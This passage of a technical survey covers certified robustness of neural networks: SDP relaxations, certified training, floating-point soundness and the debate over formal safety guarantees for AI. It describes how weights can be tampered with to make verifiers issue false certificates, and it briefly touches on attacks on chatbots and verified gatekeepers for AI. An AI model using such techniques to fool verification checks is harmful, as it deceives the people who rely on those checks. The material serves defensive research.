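They used an *interior-point method*, the standard way to solve an SDP accurately. For a network with n neurons, its running time is of order n⁶ and its memory of order n⁴, according to *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020). Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. Chiu and colleagues describe the growth in time as roughly cubic. The exact rate depends on the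 number of constraints as well as the size of P, because the solver typically stores a table with a row and a column for every constraint.

The doubly non-negative relaxation is especially computationally demanding because it has a constraint for every entry of P. When Zhang and colleagues tried to solve it directly, the solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. P covers two variables for each of the 143 inputs, neurons and outputs, so it has about 41,000 distinct entries. A square table with that many rows and columns takes about 14 gigabytes.

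Verifying a ten-class classifier normally takes nine SDPs per image, one for each wrong class. Boyer and colleagues combine them into one by adding variables that select the wrong class with the highest score. In the exact problem these variables are 0 or 1, but the SDP also allows values in between. This can loosen the bound but cannot produce a false proof. Boyer and colleagues also remove neurons whose on/off state cannot change, and replace P with a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers.

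### Why an unfinished solution needs a dual bound

On large problems, a solver usually has to stop early. If it searches over the matrices P, its value when it stops may be below the true worst case. In the two-neuron example, if the search stops at 1.9ε, that value is not an upper bound on the output, because the network can reach 2ε.

As with linear programs, a solver avoids this by searching the dual problem instead. For any positive number s, a square root √q is at most ½(s + q/s). Applying this to both square roots in the two-neuron calculation gives

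z₁ + z₂ ≤ ε + s/2 + ε²/s

Every s gives a valid bound. Choosing s = ε gives 2.5ε, which is better than the LP bound, and the best choice, s = √2·ε, gives 2.41ε.

Dathathri and colleagues use the same principle for whole networks. They rescale the activations to lie between −1 and 1 and replace the constraints with penalties. For any permitted penalty weights, this gives an upper bound of the form c + ½vᵀMv, where c is a number, M is a matrix and v again contains 1 and the activations. If non-negative numbers κᵢ make diag(κ) − M free of negative eigenvalues, then

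vᵀMv ≤ Σκᵢvᵢ² ≤ Σκᵢ

and c + ½Σκᵢ is a valid bound. If the smallest eigenvalue is −t, adding t to every κᵢ repairs the condition. Gradient steps on the penalty weights and κ then tighten the bound.

The solver only multiplies M by vectors, so it doesn't have to store P or M. Each product takes a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network, so memory grows in proportion to n. But the usual iterative methods approach the smallest eigenvalue from above. If they stop early, t is too small and the bound may be false, so a rigorous certificate requires a guaranteed lower bound on the eigenvalue.

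Dathathri and colleagues used this solver to certify convolutional networks that had been trained to resist attacks but not to be easy to verify. Certified accuracy rose from 1 per cent with an LP to 88 per cent on handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, and from 6 to 40 per cent on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255.

### The largest networks certified

According to Chiu and colleagues, full SDPs remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers and graphics processors. Their method, SDP-CROWN, uses an SDP only to derive a better linear bound for each layer, then passes that bound through the network as CROWN does. It adds one parameter per layer.

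SDP-CROWN is for changes of limited Euclidean length, which form a ball. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball in a box, and in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a ball of radius 1 around zero, CROWN's linear lower bound is −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1, which falls to −1.71 on the ball. SDP-CROWN replaces the constant −1 with −0.71, which raises the lowest value to −1.41, the function's true minimum.

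On Chiu and colleagues' largest network, which had 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5 per cent of 200 CIFAR-10 images against changes of length up to 8/255, taking 73 seconds per image. Verifiers that combined bound propagation with branching certified at most 6 per cent, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 72.5 per cent. A much simpler method, which multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a vector, certified 47.5 per cent in about a second. Chiu and colleagues had trained the networks to keep this product small, which helps the simple method and probably makes the networks easier to certify in general. On the small digit classifier, SDP-CROWN certified only 32.5 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the full SDP, so the linear bounds lose much of the SDP's accuracy there.

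Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that Natarajan and colleagues probed for deception, has about 28,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these networks. Its attention layers also use softmax, which quadratic constraints cannot describe exactly, as they can the ReLU, because it contains exponentials.

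## Training a robust model with convex losses and relaxed bounds

Verifiers can prove little about most networks trained in the ordinary way, so developers who want a certificate usually train the network to be certifiable. Ideally they would minimise the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, but this share changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. They therefore minimise a convex loss instead. Many methods also use a relaxed bound in place of the true worst case.

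### Calibrated losses

Suppose a classifier gives an input x the score s, and the label y is 1 or −1. A convex margin loss φ, such as the logistic loss used for linear probes, is a convex function of the margin y·s. A loss is *calibrated* if, at every input, minimizing its expected value also minimizes the expected error.

For ordinary errors, calibration is easy to achieve. If the label at x is 1 with probability p, the expected loss is

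pφ(s) + (1 − p)φ(−s)

The slope of the expected loss at s = 0 is (2p − 1)φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and p is above ½, this slope is negative, so the expected loss, which is convex, is lowest at a positive score and the classifier picks the likelier label. The same argument works in reverse when p is below ½. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) cites the standard result that a convex loss that is differentiable at zero is calibrated exactly when its slope there is negative.

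### Why convex losses fail under attack

Suppose an attacker can move the input by a distance of up to ε. The *robust error* is 1 if the classifier misclassifies any point within that distance, and 0 otherwise. For a linear score wᵀx with a weight vector w of length 1, the attacker can change the score by up to ε in either direction.

When both labels are equally likely at an input, the expected loss of a score s is ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s). By convexity, this is at least φ(0), so a score of 0 minimises the loss. But the attacker can push a score of 0 to either side, so its robust error is 1 whichever label is true. No perturbation available to the attacker can change the sign of a score above ε, so such a score is wrong only half the time and has half the robust error of a score of 0.

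For example, let x = (0.6, 0) and ε = 0.1. The weights (0, 1) give a score of 0 and an expected logistic loss of 0.693, while the weights (1, 0) give a score of 0.6 and an expected loss of 0.737. Minimizing the loss therefore selects (0, 1), which has a robust error of 1.

Training on attacked inputs does not help. For a linear classifier, the worst attack lowers the margin by ε, and ½φ(s − ε) + ½φ(−s − ε) is again lowest at s = 0. In the example, the worst-case losses are 0.744 and 0.789. Dividing them by log 2 gives 1.07 and 1.14, which are valid upper bounds on the true robust errors of 1 and 0.5. A surrogate can therefore give a valid upper bound on the robust error of every classifier and still assign the lower loss to the worse one.

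This can happen even when the labels are not exactly balanced. If p = 0.52, the logistic loss is lowest at a score of log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08, which is still within the attacker's reach.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex margin loss is calibrated for linear models under attack. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, extended the result to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and to the class of all measurable functions. They also proved that the worst-case version of a convex loss is not calibrated for linear models, and Meunier and colleagues proved the same for all measurable functions. Such a function can score slightly above zero at some points within the attacker's reach and slightly below zero at others, for example 0.001 and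 −0.001. As these scores shrink toward zero, the loss approaches its minimum, but the robust error stays at 1.

### Losses that pass

A non-convex loss can still fail to be calibrated for adversarial errors. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᵐ) for a margin m, is non-convex and calibrated for ordinary errors. But its values at s and −s always add up to 1, so when the two labels are equally likely, every score minimises the expected loss, including 0. Meunier and colleagues show that a loss can be calibrated for adversarial errors only if a score of 0 does not minimise the expected loss in this case. For decreasing losses that are calibrated for ordinary errors and strictly decreasing near zero, this condition is also sufficient.

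Shifting the sigmoid to the right satisfies the condition. With a shift of 1, the expected loss at even odds is 0.73 for a score of 0 and 0.51 for a score of 5, so training pushes scores away from the boundary. Bao and colleagues show that a shifted ramp loss, which is flat on both sides of a straight slope, also satisfies the condition for linear models. In their illustration, training with this loss left 1.2 per cent of points close enough to the boundary for the attacker to move them across it, compared with 10.4 per cent for a shifted hinge loss, which is convex. The hinge loss made fewer ordinary errors.

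Calibration treats each input separately, but under attack the error at one input depends on the scores at its neighbours, and the best choices for two nearby inputs may conflict. Minimising a calibrated loss over a whole distribution therefore may not minimise the error over that distribution. A loss for which it does is called *consistent*. Bao and colleagues stated that calibration implies consistency, but later withdrew the claim in a corrigendum after other researchers found a counterexample. Meunier and colleagues could prove only a weaker property for shifted losses.

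The negative theorems are also of little use for predicting how a particular training run will turn out. They allow any distribution of labels, including inputs whose label is nearly a coin toss, and few photographs are that ambiguous. Bao and colleagues prove that convex losses can be calibrated if the label probabilities stay far enough from ½. For the logistic loss with ε = 0.1, the attacker cannot flip the sign of the ideal score once the more likely label has a probability above 52.5 per cent.

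Adversarial training with a convex loss works fairly well in practice. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, and it classified 73 per cent of test images correctly under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 2/255. In a deep network, a loss that is convex in the scores is not convex in the weights, so a developer gives up less by switching to a non-convex loss than they would with a linear model.

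### The paradox of certified training

Adversarial training trains on the worst input an attack finds, so its loss is a lower bound on the true worst case. *Certified training* uses an upper bound instead. It relaxes the network to get a lower limit on the correct class's score and upper limits on the others, then applies the usual loss to these limits. Minimising this loss should make more inputs certifiable, and a tighter relaxation should work better.

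Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same small convolutional network on handwritten digits with each of five relaxations, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness by applying it to an ordinary network and taking the area under the curve of certified images against attack size.

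| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Images certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

hBox keeps the equations of the affine layers but encloses each unstable ReLU in a box. CROWN-IBP (R) uses interval bounds for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the output. DeepZ differs from CROWN only in the line it places below each unstable ReLU.

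Each network was certified with the relaxation it had been trained on. This should have favoured the tighter relaxations, yet interval bounds still certified the most inputs. Jovanović and colleagues prove that a strictly tighter relaxation can always certify at least as many inputs as a looser one if the weights are chosen to maximise that number. This is because, with the best weights for the looser relaxation, the tighter one certifies every input the looser one does. hBox is strictly tighter than interval bounds, so weights that let it certify at least as many inputs must exist, but training failed to find them. The loss may be partly responsible, because training minimises the loss and not the number of uncertified inputs.

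### Jumps and complicated slopes

Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is that some relaxations make the loss discontinuous in the weights. Consider the neuron ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. For w between −1 and 1, its true minimum is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU below by either zero or its input, whichever encloses the smaller area. When w is just below 0, it uses zero, and the bound is 1. When w is just above 0, it uses the input, and the bound is w. Moving w from −0.01 to 0.01 therefore drops the bound from 1 to 0.01, and the slope on either side does not reflect this drop. The interval bound stays at 1 throughout.

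The other cause is *sensitivity*, or how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. In CROWN and DeepZ, the top edge of each triangle has slope u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on the weights, and each further layer multiplies and adds such ratios. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the resulting bounds can be ratios of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

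In Jovanović and colleagues' experiments, every relaxation except interval bounds had at least one of these defects. But the defects do not fully predict which relaxations certify the most inputs. CROWN-IBP (R) has both defects, yet it certified more inputs than DeepZ, which has only one, in all six comparisons, and it slightly beat interval bounds in one of them. The researchers also altered existing relaxations to remove one defect at a time, but this often made another property worse, and none of the altered versions beat interval bounds.

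### Smoothing the loss

A more direct test is to remove the irregularities and see whether tight relaxations then outperform looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over Gaussian noise added to those weights. They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable. In the one-neuron example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 replaces the jump with a gradual fall in the average bound, from 0.98 at w = −0.2 to 0.22 at w = 0.2. The noise must be large enough to remove the bad optima but not so large that it flattens the loss or moves its minimum.

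The average has no usable formula, so they estimate its slope by sampling. Their first method, PGPE, adds a random change to the weights, subtracts the same change from the original weights, and compares the two losses. The table shows the percentage of images certified for a small three-layer network, with the same complete verifier used for every entry.

| Data and change per pixel | Interval, ordinary | Interval, smoothed | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, smoothed |
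|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

With PGPE smoothing, CROWN beat interval bounds in all four settings. This supports the view that optimisation causes the paradox, but part of the reversal came from PGPE making interval training worse every time. For the larger perturbations, interval training without smoothing still gave the best result overall.

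PGPE needs hundreds of loss evaluations per step. A second method, up to 40 times faster, averages the gradients at two perturbed settings of the weights. It handled larger networks, even though averaging gradients misses jumps. At w = 0 in the example, the average gradient is 0.5, while the smoothed bound has a slope of −3.5. The method's success therefore suggests that jumps matter less than the other irregularities.

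On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, this method raised CROWN's certified accuracy on a five-layer network from 53.2 to 54.9 per cent. Interval training reached 45.4 per cent, so CROWN's tighter relaxation did much better on this network even without smoothing. On a wider version with 1.25 million parameters, smoothed CROWN certified 59.3 per cent, and MTL-IBP, one of the leading methods, certified 56.4 per cent. But CROWN training was too computationally demanding for Balauca and colleagues to run on the standard seven-layer network, which has about 17 million parameters and on which the leading methods get their best results.

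### Unsound in training, sound afterwards

Pure interval training has a different drawback. Interval bounds grow with depth, so the network can keep them small only by giving up much of its capacity, and its accuracy on unaltered inputs falls. Adversarial training preserves more accuracy but produces networks that verifiers can rarely certify. The leading methods combine the two. MTL-IBP minimises

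(1 − α) × (loss at the attacked input) + α × (interval bound on the loss)

Suppose the attack finds a loss of 0.2, the true worst case is 0.5 and the interval bound is 3. With α = 0.05, the combined loss is 0.34, which is not a sound bound because it is below the true worst case. SABR, another leading method, makes a similar compromise by computing interval bounds over a small box around the attacked input instead of over the whole set.

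This unsoundness creates no false certificates, because certificates don't depend on the training loss. After training, a sound verifier checks each image by branch and bound, typically for up to 10 or 17 minutes. The interval term only has to keep the network easy to bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

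### The best results so far

Two methods from 2026 also use *distillation*, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained network that is accurate but hard to verify. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student to match the teacher's internal features, while Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains it to match the teacher's class probabilities. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched the training settings of existing methods more thoroughly in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. For each task, the table gives the highest certified accuracy in these three works, excluding networks trained on extra generated data.

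| Data and change per pixel | Method | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.3 | 98.5 |
| Digits, 0.3 | Interval training, retuned | 98.5 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8 | 40.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ReLU networks only | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.8 | 30.7 |
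| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6 | 14.1 |

SortNet is an older design in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any input. It does well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but poorly on TinyImageNet, where its certified accuracy was 18.2 per cent.

Progress with ReLU networks has almost stopped at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues certified 35.4 per cent with plain interval training, less than half a percentage point below AD-CERT. The newer methods have a clear advantage at 2/255, where the retuned version of SABR certified 64.4 per cent and plain interval training 56.0 per cent.

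Small differences between methods mean little, and most published figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. The team did the same in its main experiments to keep the results comparable, but when it chose settings using separate images, results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

### What certifiability costs

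De Palma compared CC-Dist networks with their adversarially trained teachers, which had the same architecture. All figures are percentages. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, so they are not directly comparable with those in the other columns.

| Data and change per pixel | Standard: teacher | Standard: CC-Dist | Under attack: teacher | Under attack: CC-Dist | Certified: teacher | Certified: CC-Dist |
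|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 1.2 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2 | 55.1 | 41.6 | 36.8 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2 | 43.8 | 34.2 | 32.3 | 17.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 40.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

Making the models certifiable lowered standard accuracy by 3 to 7 points on two of the tasks, 12 on ImageNet and 23 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The total drop from ordinary training is larger, since adversarial training itself lowers standard accuracy.

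The teachers were also more accurate under attack on every task. An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so at 8/255 the teacher's true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to 41.6 per cent. CC-Dist's is at most 36.8 per cent, but a verifier can prove most of that. The teacher may well be the more robust network, and a developer who chooses CC-Dist gives up accuracy, and possibly some robustness, in return for robustness that can be proved.

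How much accuracy to give up for certification depends on how the model will be used. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues' retuned SABR was 42.1 per cent accurate and certified 27.4 per cent of images, while MTL-IBP was 39.8 per cent accurate and certified 30.7 per cent. They recommend plotting standard and certified accuracy over many settings before choosing. A shorter time limit for verification can make these plots quicker to produce. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208 and left the best trade-offs unchanged.

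## What a certificate says about the deployed system

A robustness certificate proves a property P (such as an unchanged label) of a network f on a set of inputs D (such as all images within 2/255 per pixel of one photograph). Anyone who relies on the certificate also assumes that the deployed system computes f, that rounding doesn't change the answer, that the inputs the system will receive lie in D, and that P is what they want from the system. Most verifiers check none of these assumptions.

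Developers often change a network after verifying it, by compressing its weights, fine-tuning it or adding a step that resizes images. The proof then applies to a different function from the one deployed. A company that receives a certificate from a supplier also needs evidence that the certificate was issued for the network it bought. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would reveal any change to them, but not a change to the software that runs them.

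### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers usually store numbers in *floating-point* form, as a whole number with a limited number of digits multiplied by a power of two. Double precision allows 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) it can represent only even numbers. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 is halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it down to 2⁵³. Computed from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. In single precision, the default in most machine-learning software, the same happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

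A network adds up many products in every layer. The order of these additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the system handles at once. On parallel hardware the order can change between runs, so the same network may give slightly different outputs for the same input.

Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and *practically sound* if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval bounds can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, even when the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Suppose the verifier evaluates the sum above as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. Each step is exact, so both limits equal the correct value, 1. A deployed program that adds in the other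 order outputs 0, which lies outside the bounds. CROWN and DeepPoly have the same weakness, because for a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic.

All eight verifiers tested gave misleading results on networks deliberately built to behave differently in different computing environments. One network classified 98.1 per cent of handwritten digits correctly at one numerical precision and 0.1 per cent at another. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already used rounding errors to find images that contradicted a verifier's robustness results.

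### How often ordinary rounding matters

Deliberately built networks show what an attacker who supplies the weights could achieve. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also tested networks that nobody had tampered with. The certifier computes an upper bound L on how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input moves. It certifies an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than Lε, where ε is the permitted Euclidean distance.

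Murray attacked every certified test image for three classifiers, at the usual distances of 0.14 to 0.3, and found no false certificates. False certificates did exist for images chosen to lie almost on the boundary between two classes, but only at distances of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Rounding errors can produce a false certificate only if they exceed both the image's spare margin and the slack built into L, and in single precision they are usually far too small.

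An attack can miss counterexamples, and these networks were small, but this is good evidence that ordinary rounding rarely invalidates a certificate in single precision. Rounding is a bigger concern with the 16-bit numbers that some AI hardware uses, where Murray found false certificates at distances of up to 0.009.

When Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, each classifier lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the certifier now issued false certificates at the usual distances. It did so for at least 0.25 per cent of the certified digit images, 2.5 per cent of the certified clothing images and 7.9 per cent of the certified CIFAR-10 images. Rounding is therefore a serious concern mainly for developers who verify networks from untrusted sources.

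Rounding can also break a property that holds with no margin, even without tampering. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(1 + |x|) always increases with x. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in single precision the function's value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

### Making the proof cover the arithmetic

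One remedy is *fixed-point arithmetic*, which stores every number as a whole-number multiple of a fixed step. Sums are then exact in any order if the totals stay within range. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Converting a network to fixed point changes its weights, so the developer has to verify the converted version.

If the network stays in floating point, the verifier can include the rounding error in its bound. Murray's new method certifies an image only if the winning class leads by more than Lε + E, where E is an upper bound on the effect of rounding for every input within distance ε. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the method certified. For the last column, Murray tightened E with measurements from a double-precision run.

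| Test images | Exact arithmetic assumed | Single precision | Single precision, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Clothing | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the basic version failed to certify more than half of these images, although the attacks had found no false certificate among them. E is a worst-case bound on rounding error, and here it is much larger than the actual errors. With 16-bit numbers, the method did not certify any images.

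Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows the same order of operations and rounding rules as the deployed program. This requires a program that always uses the same order, and *TAO* (2025) notes that making software reproducible in this way reduces performance and takes engineering effort. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard.

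Another option is to verify the program code itself. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test problems in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, eight general-purpose software verifiers gave the right verdict on 11 per cent of the problems, the wrong verdict on 3 per cent and no verdict on 86 per cent.

Computer-checked proofs guard against mistakes in reasoning. Murray used AI assistance to develop the theory in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof, and then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements by hand. The Python program that issues the certificates remains unverified. A checked proof can also rest on a false assumption. Other researchers had formally verified the certifier that issued the false certificates, but their theorem assumed that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

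### Stable answers and correct answers

D may also leave out changes that matter. Murray's CIFAR-10 certificates cover changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.141. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 1/255, the smallest possible step, gives a length of √3072/255, or about 0.22. The altered image would look the same to a person, but the certificate doesn't cover it. Rotating or shifting an image usually produces a much larger change.

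P can also be weaker than it sounds. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that a certificate shows only that the label is stable. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would get a certificate for each one. If an attacker alters an image before the network receives it, the certificate may show that the *wrong* label is stable. Published certified accuracies avoid this problem by counting only correctly classified images, but once a system is deployed, nobody knows the right label in advance.

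Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They acknowledge the argument that even partial protection is an improvement, but predict that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences. They call for research into how such claims shape people's expectations. They also object on technical grounds that an attacker can use certificates to learn where *not* to search, so they say developers should show them only to trusted people.

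The gap between what a certificate proves and how the deployed system behaves is wider for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe resistance to small changes as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a robust image classifier. For a chatbot, it's hard even to state such a condition, because "harmful" has no formal definition and any text could be an attack. If every prompt that produces harmful text counts as a successful attack, so does asking the model to repeat a harmful passage, though this reveals no new weakness. Researchers usually have another language model judge the replies, but a proof about the judge's score wouldn't guarantee that a reply is harmless when the judge is mistaken.

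### The debate over formal guarantees

Some researchers nevertheless want formal guarantees for much more capable systems. Under a proposal called *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an AI system's outputs would take effect only after a verifier had checked them against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the proofs would apply only to a simplified model of the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that someone would still have to show that the model matches reality.

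*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the best answer to both, which is that the model can be vague as long as it is right. A model can be correct that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the exact temperature. To rule out infection by a virus, the essay suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a relaxation fails to certify some safe networks. While the system runs, a monitor would compare events with the model and switch to a more cautious backup if they diverged. The essay recommends the approach for well-understood domains such as electricity grids and considers it unpromising for chatbots.

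The comparison with relaxations is limited because we can prove that a triangle contains the graph of a ReLU, but only scientific evidence can support the claim that a model of the world contains everything that might happen. The monitor helps if it measures the right quantities and leaves enough time for the backup to act.

*Specifications Don't Exist*, a more recent essay from Galois, a company that sells formal verification, argues that most systems have no coherent specification to verify them against. This objection applies even if AI makes proofs easy to produce. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) are exceptions. Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF format. PDF readers repair faulty files in different ways, and the finished specification neither matched the existing readers nor settled what they should do.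 A requirement like "do no harm" will be much harder to specify than a document format.

Supporters partly accept this. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and wants better tools for people to write and audit them. Ammann directs a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks a timely international agreement is less likely, and the programme has turned to verified software, starting with cybersecurity. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, proposed a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The verified microkernel seL4 is a good precedent for this narrower aim. It withstood sustained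 attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verifier has limits that no amount of computing power can remove. This is less of a problem than it seems, because developers don't need a verifier that works for every possible system. They can design their systems to be verifiable, as a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* says in reply to a similar argument. Certified training already does this for small classifiers, but it makes them less accurate. Nobody has done it for a frontier model, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how such models behave.

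### Where a narrow certificate helps

Certificates are most useful when engineers can state the real requirement in terms of D and P. A collision-avoidance network for aircraft has a few numerical inputs, and engineers can specify which advice would be wrong in which situations. For an image classifier, a certificate rules out every attack within D, including attacks not yet invented. Murray's method takes a few milliseconds per image, so a system could run it on each new input and send uncertified ones to a person. Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal that current methods give a user.

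With language models, verifying the software around the model is more practical. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, or that limits on sending data out always hold. Such a proof can cover every possible output of the model, so nobody has to define harmful text or analyse billions of weights. The agent could still do harm with the access it has.
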